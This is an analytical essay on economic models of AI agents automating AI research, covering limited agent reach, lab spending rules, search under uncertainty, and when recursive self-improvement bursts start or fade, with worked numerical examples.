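Cunningham and Shetty describe apple-picking as a simplified version of searching for the lowest point in a bumpy landscape. Each apple is a separate patch of ground, so finding one improvement doesn't affect the value of any other. They conjecture that agents are good at searching near where they start and worse at finding distant places that may be better. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres. The machines can get over the lowest walls in a mountain range but are bad at the partial progress that lets people climb the higher ones.

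The model assumes that search is undirected, so people keep searching the low branches even after an agent has cleared them. If they instead knew where the agent had been and moved all their effort to the other 70 per cent, their rate there would rise from 0.1 to 0.1/0.7 = 0.143, which is 43 per cent faster. This is Amdahl's law from the previous section with 30 per cent of the work automated. The agent would then cause a lasting increase in the human rate as well as a jump in level.

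Directed search could also make agents less useful, because people may take the easy improvements first and leave fewer for an agent that arrives later. If people found easy improvements at a rate of 0.2 and the others at 0.057, which gives the same overall rate at the start, then after 5 units of human work only 17 per cent of the remaining improvements would be within the agent's reach. A run of 1.35 units would then remove 13 per cent of the remainder instead of 22 per cent. Earlier human work would also shorten the agent's expenditure horizon, contrary to the model's prediction.

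Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear whether directed search would significantly change their conclusions. These two cases suggest that it could, in either direction. The effect also depends on how much anyone can learn about where to search. In an earlier draft, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025), Cunningham argues that AI would add nothing if the value of every option were an independent random draw, because researchers would still have to test the options one by one. But if the values have a hidden structure, AI could help a great deal by predicting which options are worth testing.

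**Human discoveries that make room for agents.** In the earlier example of two labs, the new network design may have given agents new settings to tune. Something similar may have happened in the speedrun after November 2024, when one contributor borrowed a pattern of connections from computer vision. It made training 8 per cent faster, and later records built on it. Suppose each high-branch improvement creates new low-hanging ones worth a fifth as much, and agents find them quickly. Each human discovery on the high branches is then worth 1.2 times as much, so progress there is 20 per cent faster for as long as this continues. An agent would also do better in a test that started just after a human breakthrough. Relaxing the assumption that human discoveries create no new low-hanging improvements makes agents more valuable and the return to the old rate less complete.

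**Help for human researchers.** The model includes only agents that work alone. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) instead models AI that takes over some of a researcher's tasks. (Charles Jones, of the growth equation, is a different person.) The benefit depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

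If AI assistance raised rH from 0.1 to 0.15, people would find improvements 50 per cent faster on every branch, including those that agents can't reach. The expenditure horizon would fall from 3.4 to 2.0 units, because the agent working alone would be compared with faster people. A shorter horizon could therefore mean that AI has become more useful. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold and fourfold from two sources, both of which advise a great deal of caution. It also points out that people can do worse with AI than without it, as Becker and colleagues found in 2025, so a person and an AI working together won't necessarily outperform the better of the two working alone.

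Bottlenecks could limit the gain even when the help is good. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one only poorly makes up for doing too little of another. The apple-picking model has no such interaction, because an improvement on a low branch is worth the same whether or not anyone reaches the high ones.

The model assumes unlimited compute for experiments. If a shortage halved the agent's rate to 0.5 and left people's rate unchanged, the curves would cross at 2.3 units instead of 3.4. The agent would still level off at 0.7, but later. If the shortage halved both rates, the curves would cross at 6.9 units, because all progress would take twice as many units. A shortage would probably slow agents more than people, at least for now. Experiments made up most of the cost of METR's agent runs, whereas the two speedrun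 contributors it interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

That is decent evidence for ignoring compute on NanoGPT, where a training run takes under two minutes, but much weaker evidence for ignoring it on the largest models, where METR says testing a change to pre-training may take millions of dollars of training.

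Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labs can replace compute with research labour. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for a lack of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two were instead strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution close to zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute. They say that limited data, especially on wages and research compute, restrict their conclusions.

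Values between these extremes can still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. A lab at this limit would no longer be short of ideas, so extending an agent's reach would do little for it. In a note on self-improvement, METR (2026) lists data, training compute, the compute for running models, and experiments as possible bottlenecks, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

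### What experiments on today's agents can reveal

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that statistics on past research can't settle these questions. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much less they achieve with fewer chips. They also want to test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and to measure how much software progress is really due to better data. They admit that only a few companies can afford to test a method at the largest scale, and that researchers may still interpret the results with a flawed model.

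A post on the forum LessWrong uses the apple-picking model to argue that such experiments would reveal little for now. Because today's agents can do only part of AI research, their returns will diminish in any experiment over the next year or two, even if agents that could do all of it would cause an explosion. Most models that predict an explosion assume full automation, so diminishing returns today wouldn't be evidence against them.

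The worked example supports the first half of this argument. If λ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the crossing point moves from 3.4 to 23 units, and at 0.99 it is 46. At 1 there is no crossing, and the agent stays ahead at any budget. An experiment at 0.3 can measure the agent's current reach and speed, but it can't establish whether a later agent will get to 1.

The objection is weaker against the experiments on compute. Who invented a method has little to do with whether it works in a large training run as well as a small one, so experiments that test this should still be useful after full automation. The case is less clear for experiments with random compute budgets, since better researchers might need fewer tests to get the same result.

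The LessWrong post recommends that labs run the experiments anyway. Good designs take several attempts, and researchers have more time to work on them now than they will when AI is close to automating their field. A lab that has already built the tools could repeat the experiments on each new generation of agents with little extra work.

A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article would rather study what stops AI from doing the remaining tasks, such as needing too much data or being unable to keep learning on the job. In the apple-picking model, this means asking what limits λ. Repeated tests of agents' returns would show whether λ is rising, but not what limits it.

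## How a lab's spending rule changes the predicted rate of progress

The apple-picking model describes how much people and agents find for each unit of spending, but predicting progress also requires a rule for how the lab divides its money. Cunningham and Shetty use a greedy rule, under which the lab spends each unit where it will immediately find the most improvements. No other rule does better as long as the agent's reach is fixed, but the greedy rule can perform badly when today's research changes what the lab can do later.

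### When to stop paying for the agent

The marginal returns to agents and people are

agents: λ × rA × exp(−rH·xH − rA·xA)

people: rH × [λ × exp(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − λ) × exp(−rH·xH)]

Dividing the first by the second cancels exp(−rH·xH), the effect of past human work:

agents' return / people's return = (rA/rH) × s

Here s is the share of the remaining improvements that the agent can reach, λ·exp(−rA·xA) / [λ·exp(−rA·xA) + 1 − λ]. The agent is the better buy as long as s is above rH/rA. In the running example (λ = 0.3, rH = 0.1, rA = 1), the agent searches the improvements within its reach ten times as fast as people do, so it is worth paying for until only a tenth of the remaining improvements are within its reach. This share starts at 30 per cent and falls to 10 per cent when xA reaches 1.35.

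Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for xA gives Cunningham and Shetty's general stopping point:

xA = (1/rA) × ln[λ(rA − rH) / ((1 − λ)rH)]

The formula applies only if the agent starts ahead (λ × rA greater than rH). Otherwise the greedy lab never pays for it.

The lab's saving peaks at the stopping point of 1.35 units, well before the expenditure horizon of 3.4 units. At 1.35 units the agent has done the work of 2.51 units of human spending, so the lab has saved 1.16 units. A lab that confused average with marginal returns would keep spending on the agent until the agent's average return had fallen to that of human spending. This happens at the expenditure horizon, where the saving is back to zero.

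A lab doesn't always spend more on a better agent. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the point at which the lab stops spending from 1.35 to 1.79 units. Doubling the agent's speed, rA, instead lowers it to 1.05 units, even though the faster agent has found 26 per cent of all improvements by the time spending stops, compared with 22 per cent for the original agent. An outsider who saw a lab cut its spending on agents might therefore wrongly conclude that they had performed poorly, even if the lab had cut spending because it bought better ones.

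### Why the greedy rule is optimal when reach is fixed

The ratio of the two returns depends only on how much the lab has spent on agents, and it falls with every additional unit spent. The greedy rule is therefore the best one at every budget.

At any budget, a lab that gives the agent more than 1.35 units would find more by moving a little money to people. If the agent gets less than 1.35 units and people get anything at all, the lab would find more by moving money to the agent. The best division therefore gives the agent the first 1.35 units and people the rest. A greedy lab reaches this division at any budget without planning ahead.

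The order of spending doesn't affect the final result, because the remaining share of improvements depends only on the totals spent on people and on the agent. If a lab spent 3.65 units on people and then 1.35 on the agent, 0.540 of the improvements would remain, the same as under the greedy rule. But it would be behind for most of the way, with 0.694 remaining after 3.65 units, compared with 0.618 for the greedy lab. This independence from order makes the model a little more realistic than it looks, since labs keep their researchers working while the agent works.

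The table compares several rules at a budget of 5 units. Log progress is ln(1/remaining), which equals algorithmic efficiency when β is 1. The comparisons are deduced from Cunningham and Shetty's equation, using the same made-up values as before.

| Rule | Agents | People | Remaining | Log progress | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.35 | 3.65 | 0.540 | 0.616 | +23% |
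| Equal split | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.564 | 0.572 | +14% |
| People only | 0 | 5 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Agent until average returns are equal | 3.43 | 1.57 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Agents only | 5 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.354 | −29% |

With a budget of 50 units, log progress is 5.116 for the greedy lab and 5.000 for a lab with only people. The difference is 0.116 at both budgets, but its share of the total has fallen from 23 per cent to about 2 per cent. The agent has raised the level of progress without changing the later rate.

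This result depends on the lab moving its spending back to people when the agent stops finding much. A lab that always splits its budget equally between people and the agent is ahead of a lab with only people until each has spent about 6.9 units. After that it falls behind, because half its money keeps going to an agent that finds almost nothing. At 50 units of spending its log progress is 2.86, which is 43 per cent less than people alone would have made. Its long-run rate of progress per unit of spending is half the greedy lab's, although the two labs have identical agents.

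A forecaster who watches a greedy lab too briefly can also overestimate its progress. The first unit of spending brings log progress of 0.210. Extrapolating this to 50 units gives 10.5, about twice what the lab would achieve.

### The assumption that agents take everything within reach

When Cunningham and Shetty let agents improve from one generation to the next, they drop the stopping rule and assume that each generation finds every improvement within its reach before the next one arrives. They make this assumption to keep the model simple, and they think it is reasonable because labs will keep paying for agents until the returns are low.

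A lab that stops spending on an agent once its marginal return falls to that of people leaves some improvements within the agent's reach unfound. In the running example, the first jump is 0.222 under this rule, but it would be 0.300 if the agent found everything within reach. Assuming that the agent finds everything therefore overstates the first jump by 35 per cent. In this model an agent never finds everything, and finding 99 per cent of what it can reach takes 4.6 units. The last 3.26 of those units yield only 0.075 of all improvements, whereas people given the same 3.26 units would find 0.216, nearly three times as much.

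The assumption becomes more accurate as agents search faster relative to people. If, within its reach, the agent searched 100 times as fast as people, the greedy lab would stop at a jump of 0.293, and the overstatement would be only 2 per cent. A modeller who wants to use the assumption should therefore check how large rA/rH is for the problem being modelled. The ratio may be very large for speeding up code that an agent can test in seconds, and much smaller where every test needs an expensive training run.

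The two rules would also produce different patterns in a lab's records. When a lab stops at equal returns, the rate of log progress per unit falls gradually from 0.3 to 0.1 and stays there. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the curve has no kink at the switch. If the lab instead continued to 4.6 units, the rate would fall to about 0.004, then jump back to 0.1 when people took over. A sudden recovery like this in real data would be a sign that the lab had overspent on agents.

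### Research that pays off later

The proof that the greedy rule is optimal works because human spending reduces both returns in the same proportion. The proof fails if spending now changes later returns in some other way, for instance if better algorithms make the next generation of agents more capable.

A greedy lab, which counts only this year's returns, spends too little on research in total if this year's progress also makes next year's research more valuable. Suppose that spending x million dollars on research this year produces progress worth 2√x million dollars. The greedy lab stops at $1 million, where one more dollar of spending would produce one dollar of progress, and its progress is worth $2 million. Now suppose that every dollar of progress this year also adds 50 cents to the value of next year's research. A lab that counted this would spend $2.25 million, and its progress would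 be worth $3 million this year and another $1.5 million next year.

How much progress a greedy lab loses by not planning ahead depends on how fast returns fall. The elasticity of progress to spending in this example is 0.5. If it were 0.1, the forward-looking lab would spend 57 per cent more than the greedy one but make only about 5 per cent more progress. So a forecaster who believes that returns to spending on agents fall steeply doesn't need to worry much about whether labs plan that spending ahead. Planning matters more for human research if returns to it fall slowly.

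Planning ahead can also change how the lab divides a given budget. In the earlier extension, each human discovery on the high branches opens up new low-hanging improvements worth a fifth as much. A greedy lab ignores this bonus and still stops paying the agent at 1.35 units, while a lab that counted it would switch to people at about 1.17 units. The difference is small but would grow with the size of the bonus.

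### Waiting for a better agent

A greedy lab also ignores the possibility that a job will soon be cheaper. Suppose it has just spent 1.35 units on the current agent, and a new agent with the same speed but a reach of 0.6 is about to arrive. The remaining improvements are 0.778 of the original total. Nearly half of them, 0.378 of the total, will be within the new agent's reach, but the lab still pays people to look for them.

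In another example deduced from the equation, finding all the improvements would be worth 20 units, and each improvement is worth the same. Human work is then worth its cost until half of the improvements remain. The greedy lab spends 4.42 units on people to get to that point, and they find improvements worth 5.56 units. But the new agent that arrives next would have found many of the same improvements, so the human work added only 3.30 units of value, including 0.44 units saved on running the agent. The lab has lost 1.12 units by not waiting.

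The loss depends on how the lab values progress. If it cares about log progress for a fixed total budget, it loses nothing by paying people early, because they remove the same proportion of the remainder before and after the new agent arrives. The waste in that case comes from spending on the old agent, since 1.35 units spent on it save only 0.46 units on its successor. A lab expecting the new agent within days would therefore do better not to run the old one.

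A lab that waits also has to do without the improvements until the new agent arrives. If that takes a year, a year's use of them could easily be worth more than 1.12 units. Labs also release models so often that a better agent is nearly always on the way, so a lab that always waited would never pay people at all. Nobody would then find the improvements that even the next agent can't reach. If the lab knew which improvements those were, it could put its people to work on them now and avoid the loss altogether. That takes good judgement about what the next agent will be able to do, which may be harder to find than the money.

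### Agents that only take immediate gains

The agent, like the lab, can be greedy, accepting only changes that bring an immediate gain. This does no harm in the apple-picking model, because improvements don't interact. Improvements to a real algorithm often do interact, so a greedy agent can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a point that is better than everything near it but worse than something further away.

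Suppose one setting of a training program has seven possible values, in order, for which the program takes 100, 96, 93, 95, 98, 90 and 80 hours respectively. An agent that starts at the first value and moves to a neighbour only if the program gets faster will stop at the third, because the fourth is slower. It never reaches the seventh, and a second run from the same starting point stops at the same place. But if a person tries the sixth value on a hunch, the agent can start from there and find the best value in one step.

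The agent could test all of the options if there were only seven values, but 20 settings with seven values each give about 80 quadrillion combinations, so it needs some idea of where to look. Real research has this problem when two changes only work together. For example, a new rule for updating a network's weights may look worse than the old one until somebody also changes the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

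Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents search best near where they start. They cite Karpathy's remark that his agents felt "cagey" on open-ended ideas, which is suggestive but is only one researcher's impression. Getting stuck also isn't necessarily a permanent limit on agents. A lab could tell its agents to accept temporary losses, or start them from many places, and pay for the extra tests. If this worked, agents would level off later than the greedy runs suggest.

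### How to choose among uncertain options

Economists have studied when to try a long shot before a safer option. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) found the best order in which to examine several options with unknown rewards when the searcher has to pay to learn each reward and keeps only the best one. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem, with each option as a closed box.

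Weitzman's rule gives each box a *reservation price*, z. This is the reward that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. If there is no delay, z solves

cost of opening the box = expected value of max(reward − z, 0)

The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once the best reward found so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation price.

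Suppose a lab will use one of two network designs. Testing design A costs 3, and its reward is equally likely to be 12 or 8. Testing design B costs 4, and it has a 20 per cent chance of a reward of 40 and otherwise yields nothing. A lab that considers only the expected gain from its next test will choose A, because the gain is 10 − 3 = 7 for A and 8 − 4 = 4 for B. A lab that follows Weitzman's rule will test B first, because B has the higher reservation price, at 20 compared with 7 for A.

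The rule is right, because the lab's expected profit is 9.6 if it starts with B and 9.0 if it starts with A. If it starts with A, it will want to test B whatever it learns. If it starts with B and B works, it can skip A and save the cost of testing it. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) discusses an example of Weitzman's with the same pattern, in which the box that seems better on cost, expected value and risk should be opened second.

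Weitzman's rule suits a choice between designs that can't be combined. It fits the apple-picking model poorly, because a lab can usually keep every improvement it finds. If A and B could go into the same program, the lab would test both, and the order would affect only how soon it got the gains. The rule also assumes that the rewards are independent, so opening one box reveals nothing about the others, whereas in research, learning about related options can be the main reason to try something.

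### Researchers who don't gain from later discoveries

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) centres on how answering one research question improves everybody's guesses about nearby ones. It places questions along a line and assumes that their answers follow a Brownian path, a random curve that tends to drift further from its starting point the longer it goes on. Nearby questions therefore have similar answers.

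Suppose researchers know the answer at point 0 and nothing to the right of it. Their uncertainty about the answer at point 4, measured by its variance, is 4. If someone then answers the question at point 8, the variance at point 4 falls to 2, because there is now a known answer on each side. A researcher working at point 4 then has a better idea of where to look and is more likely to succeed.

The researcher who reached point 8 gets little credit for this. Carnehl and Schneider call such distant discoveries *moonshots*. A moonshot is worth less at first than a discovery closer to existing knowledge, but it guides the researchers who later fill in the gap. Researchers who choose their own questions pick ones that are too narrow, and they fail too often. A patient planner who could direct just one researcher would choose a moonshot, provided that research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

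In the 2022 draft of the paper, Carnehl and Schneider study how a long-lived funder could get a series of short-lived researchers to attempt moonshots. They found that the funder has to reward the discovery afterwards, even if it also pays the whole cost of the research.

An agent run is short-lived in much the same sense. It ends after hours or days with a score for its own result, and that score doesn't rise if the work helps the next run. If the comparison holds, making agents cheaper would produce more small improvements but not bolder ones, unless labs also score agents on what their discoveries make possible. Nobody has tested this on agents, and the model was written to describe human scientists. Scoring an agent on the later discoveries its work makes possible would also be difficult, because the lab would have to wait for them.

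The case for moonshots is disputed. Gans's *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* uses a simpler version of the model that gives exact formulas. According to its abstract, going far out and then filling in the gap is never the best plan for society when its welfare is compared directly with that of the alternatives. The original case for moonshots relies instead on research costs and effects on later researchers.

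The argument for moonshots is weaker for a lab, which can tell its staff and agents what to work on and so has less need for a moonshot to influence what later researchers choose. A lab would still benefit if a distant discovery made later searches easier. An accurate forecast therefore requires an estimate of how much of the lab's search effort comes from not knowing where to look, which neither version of the model can provide.

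### Growth models in which investors plan ahead

Most of the growth models described so far have no spending rule of this kind. In Kwa's forecast, staff and compute follow growth rates he chose in advance. Cunningham and colleagues list the decision to automate research among the things they still want to model.

The version of the model with an economic feedback loop uses a "Solow-like" assumption, named after the economist Robert Solow, whose growth model has people invest a fixed share of output. Investment in compute and data then rises by 1 per cent whenever output rises by 1 per cent. News about future agents doesn't change investment until output has grown.

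Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy under a planner who knows what is coming and chooses investment to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption over time. The planner decides how much to spend on chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. Software efficiency follows the Jones equation, with research spending in place of the number of researchers. Because the planner foresees the later returns, it can invest heavily in AI long before AI automates much work. How much it invests early depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less the planner values future consumption than consumption today.

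Epoch AI warns that this could bias the results substantially upwards. A company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, since rivals learn from it too, so real companies will probably invest less than the planner. To allow for this, *GATE* has an optional "wedge", ξ. If ξ is 4, the planner acts as if four dollars of research had the effect of one. With a research exponent of 0.5, it would then expect research to raise efficiency at only half the true rate. (A modeller who wants to copy this should derive the marginal return afresh. The formula printed in the paper leaves out a factor of 1/ξ, and without it a wedge above 1 makes research look more productive when the exponent is below 1.)

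Epoch AI calls this planner "myopic", but it still plans decades ahead and merely undervalues research, so it is not greedy in the sense used here. It makes one plan under its mistaken belief and never revises it, even as research turns out to be more productive than it expected.

Another option makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner considers several possible curves relating compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves look the same at first, but all except one level off before full automation. The planner rules out curves as evidence comes in, and this uncertainty can lower or delay investment. This matters for agents with limited reach, because a cautious investor could delay the research that would show whether their reach can be extended.

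Labs seem to fall between the two approaches. Cunningham and colleagues report that most of the labs' budgets come from money raised on investors' expectations rather than from current revenue. A rule that ties investment to current output leaves out this funding. The planner, on the other hand, has perfect foresight, while investors' expectations can be wrong. A forecaster could run a model under both rules and treat the gap between the results as part of the uncertainty. *GATE* can't show how a lab should divide its money between agents and people, because it measures software progress with a single number.

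### What a lab's budget reveals about its research

The spending rule also affects how researchers estimate their models. They want to know the elasticity of a lab's research to its staff, its experimental compute and its agent time. Labs don't publish these elasticities and may not know them, so Cunningham and colleagues propose inferring them from each input's share of the research budget.

If a lab gets its research done at the lowest possible cost, its budget can be used to estimate how much its research depends on each input. Such a lab adjusts its spending until an extra dollar would add the same amount of research whichever input it was spent on. Each input's marginal product is then proportional to its price. Multiplying both by the quantity the lab buys shows that spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity, which is the percentage increase in research from 1 per cent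 more of that input. If doubling every input also doubles the research done, the elasticities add up to 1, and each equals the input's share of the budget. A lab that spends 60 per cent of its budget on experimental compute would then get 0.6 per cent more research from 1 per cent more compute.

In the running example, the greedy lab has a budget of 5 units and spends 27 per cent of it on agents. Its log progress rises by 0.22 per cent for each 1 per cent added to agent spending and by 0.59 per cent for each 1 per cent added to human spending. These elasticities add up to 0.81, and the agents' share of that sum is also 27 per cent, so the budget shares give the correct relative size of the two elasticities. However, the budget shares overstate both elasticities, because the shares add up to 1. The lab that splits its budget equally spends 50 per cent on agents, but their share of the summed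 elasticities is only 25 per cent. An analyst who relied on this lab's budget shares would conclude that the next dollar spent on agents adds as much progress as the next dollar spent on people, when it adds only a third as much.

An error like this can carry over into estimates of the return to research, r. Suppose that in one year a lab's staff doubles, its experimental compute triples and its algorithmic efficiency grows 2.6-fold. If staff and compute each have an elasticity of 0.5, research effort has grown 2.45-fold and r is 1.07. But if the lab overspends on compute, putting 80 per cent of its budget into it, an analyst who used budget shares as elasticities would calculate that research effort had grown 2.77-fold and that r was 0.94. The two values of r are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates when AI does all the research.

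Cunningham and colleagues' figure for growth in research effort mostly avoids this problem. They take both staff and experimental compute to have grown about threefold a year, so research effort also grows about threefold however the budget is divided between them. Compute for running agents is the exception. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If the company had been minimising its costs at both the start and end of that period, the elasticity of its research to that compute would have risen about as fast as the compute's share of spending. Better models could explain part of such a rise, but the company was probably also still working out how much to use them, which would mean that at least one of the two shares was far from the optimum.

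Cunningham and colleagues accept that labs may not minimise costs, but argue that budget shares are still informative because they reflect what labs believe about each input. That is fair, but if labs are wrong about their agents, an estimate based on their budgets will contain the same error.

A lab's budget is also an unreliable guide to current elasticities when the lab plans ahead, even if it makes no mistakes. The forward-looking lab switched to people at 1.17 units, when the agent's immediate return was still about 18 per cent higher than people's, because human discoveries would create more room for agents to contribute later. Its budget therefore understates agents' current marginal contribution. Correcting for this would require knowing how far ahead the lab looks, which its accounts don't show.

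## What happens when progress makes the next agents more able

In the examples so far, agents have improved for reasons outside the model. But when agents work on AI research, the improvements they find also go into building their successors. Cunningham and Shetty add this feedback in a second version of the apple-picking model, in which the robot eats the apples and grows taller. They present it as a proof of concept.

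The model moves forward one generation of agents at a time. Reach, λ, is now a height on the tree, and F(λ) is the share of improvements below that height. (If improvements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(λ) equals λ, so reach is still a share.) People can reach height 1, and they have already found a share h of the improvements between λ and 1. Each generation takes everything below λ, an assumption that overstated the first jump by 35 per cent in the running example. The total found is then

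a = F(λ) + h × [F(1) − F(λ)]

and the next generation's reach is

next λ = c × max(0, a − ā)

The constant ā is the total number of improvements that people have to find before anyone can build a useful agent, and c sets how much reach each further improvement adds. (Cunningham and Shetty write β for c, but their β is unrelated to the Jones exponent.) The straight-line relationship between improvements and reach is a simplification, and no data support it yet.

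### The ratio between one gain and the next

Suppose a new generation reaches higher than the last by a small amount, Δ. The newly reachable strip of the tree contains f(λ) × Δ improvements, where f is their density at the edge of reach. People have already found a share h of these, so the agents add (1 − h) × f(λ) × Δ to the total. Multiplying this by c gives the next gain in reach. Each gain is therefore k times the one before, where

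k = c × f(λ) × (1 − h)

Cunningham and Shetty state that progress sustains itself without further human work if c × f(λ) is greater than 1. This condition applies to the special case in which people have found nothing beyond the agents' reach. If people have found 40 per cent of what lies beyond that reach, c is 1.5 and f(λ) is 1, then c × f(λ) is 1.5 but k is 0.9, so the gains shrink.

The table shows two cases, both with an even spread of improvements (f = 1), h = 0.4, a starting reach of 0.3 and a first gain of 0.05. They differ in c, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so k is 0.6 and 1.2 respectively.

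| Gains so far | Reach if k = 0.6 | Reach if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.415 | 0.672 |
| 7 | 0.422 | 0.946 |

With k at 0.6, the gains add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.6) = 0.125, so reach never passes 0.425. The feedback still raises the total gain to two and a half times the first gain. With k at 1.2, each gain is a fifth larger than the last, and the eighth takes agents past height 1, the limit of human reach.

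Nobody has searched above that height, so the factor (1 − h) drops out. If improvements were just as dense there, k would rise from 1.2 to 2, and progress would speed up sharply soon after agents overtook people. But there may be far fewer improvements there, and we can't tell from the record of human research.

Human work strengthens the feedback by adding to the total found, which makes the next agents more able, but it also weakens the feedback by leaving them less to find. If people keep working in the second case and, in each generation, find a tenth of the remaining improvements beyond the agents' reach, then after two generations h has passed 0.5 and k has fallen below 1, so progress would no longer sustain itself if people stopped. Progress is still faster with their help, and agents pass human reach on the fifth gain instead of the eighth.

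Cunningham and Shetty also give the condition in terms of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent can complete. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. This test may disagree with the one based on reach. In the earlier static example, raising reach from 0.9 to 0.99 moved the crossing point with people from 23 to 46 units, and raising it to 0.999 would move it to 69. The second gain in reach is a tenth of the first but adds the same 23 units to the horizon, so whether progress seems to be fading can depend on the measure used.

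### Bursts that start and stop

Even if people find nothing more, k falls as agents reach higher if improvements get sparser further up the tree. Suppose density is 2 × (1 − λ), so three quarters of the improvements are on the lower half of the tree. People have found 40 per cent of everything when the first useful agent appears, with a reach of 0.05. If c is 1.25, then

k = 1.25 × 2 × (1 − λ) × 0.6 = 1.5 × (1 − λ)

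This starts near 1.5 and drops below 1 once reach passes a third. The gains in the first eight generations are 0.050, 0.073, 0.100, 0.124, 0.133, 0.117, 0.081 and 0.044, and reach eventually settles at about 0.75.

For five generations, each gain is larger than the last, and a forecaster looking only at their size could easily predict an explosion. The ratio between successive gains is an earlier warning because it falls from the start (1.46, 1.37, 1.24, 1.07, then 0.88). But real measurements are noisy, and five generations would give only four ratios. One year of faster progress is even weaker evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report in which METR estimated a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Such a doubling could come from the middle of a burst or from a k that stays above 1.

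A burst can also begin late, even if gains are fading today. If the tree has a sparse stretch with a dense one above it, k may be below 1 for several generations and then rise above 1, provided human work gets the agents through the sparse stretch.

### Why separate jumps can look smooth

Each generation of agents in the model brings a jump, but a chart of progress will show steps only if the jumps are far enough apart. Suppose a lab releases one new agent a year, and each makes the lab's algorithms 12.7 per cent more efficient within a fortnight. Monthly measurements will show one jump and eleven months of ordinary human progress. If the lab releases an agent every month and each adds 1 per cent, the chart will show steady growth, with the same total after a year.

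Ord gives a physical example of the same effect. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps, but each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, so listeners often don't notice the steps. In AI research, the steps are also harder to notice because different labs' jumps fall on different dates, and between releases labs keep updating the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

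A pause in upgrading the agents would help to show whether a smooth trend came from repeated jumps or from a lasting speed-up. If a lab kept the same agents for several months and they had already made all the improvements they could, its progress would fall back towards the human rate. If the agents had made its researchers permanently faster, most of the speed-up would remain.

The pace of releases also affects how soon the effects of a given k appear. With k at 1.2, the eight gains needed to pass human reach take four years if each generation takes six months, and 16 months if each takes two months. With k at 0.6, faster releases bring the total gain of 0.125 sooner but don't make it larger. Ord notes that doubling times hide this difference, since a cycle that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two.

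The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form of self-improvement has already begun and that labs are releasing models faster. Its source for the faster releases is a Reddit thread. The post also suggests that the biggest cause may be the growing industry that sells labs practice tasks for training their models. If that is right, part of the faster pace comes from an input that labs buy, so the pace is weak evidence about k.

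### When AI improves only one component

In the apple-picking model, a burst ends because agents run short of improvements to find. Cunningham and colleagues, in their paper of September 2026, describe a "growth spurt" that can end while agents are still finding plenty. Overall efficiency, A, depends on two components, and AI helps to improve only the second. If both are necessary and their compute costs add up, then

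1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for each component, and people make no progress on the first. If agents double the efficiency of the second component, the run uses 75 units, and overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent. A tenfold improvement reduces the total to 55 units, an overall gain of 82 per cent, and a hundredfold improvement reduces it to 50.5, a gain of 98 per cent. Even if the second component needed no compute, the run would still use 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. If the second component had initially used 90 per cent of the compute, the limit would be tenfold.

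The feedback weakens along the way. A 1 per cent improvement in the second component raises overall efficiency by s per cent, where s is that component's share of the cost. This share falls from a half to a third after the first doubling, and to 9 per cent after a tenfold improvement. Under this cost formula, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for overall efficiency to accelerate becomes

d + m × s − (1 − s) > 1

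Here d is the direct effect of the second component's efficiency on further improvements to it (1 − β in the Jones equation), and m is the feedback through more capable AI, measured as the percentage increase in new improvements when overall efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The last term accounts for the shrinking share.

With made-up values of 0.5 for d and 3 for m, the left side starts at 1.5, so efficiency accelerates. The left side falls to 1 when s reaches 0.375. By then the second component costs 30 units and the whole run costs 80, so the acceleration ends after an overall gain of only 25 per cent. Progress on the second component keeps accelerating until that component costs 10 units. A benchmark that covered only the kind of work agents are good at would therefore show acceleration well after overall progress had begun to slow.

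After the burst, overall efficiency grows about as fast as people can improve the first component. A lab would probably move its researchers to that component, which would help. The burst could restart if a later generation of agents learned to work on it.

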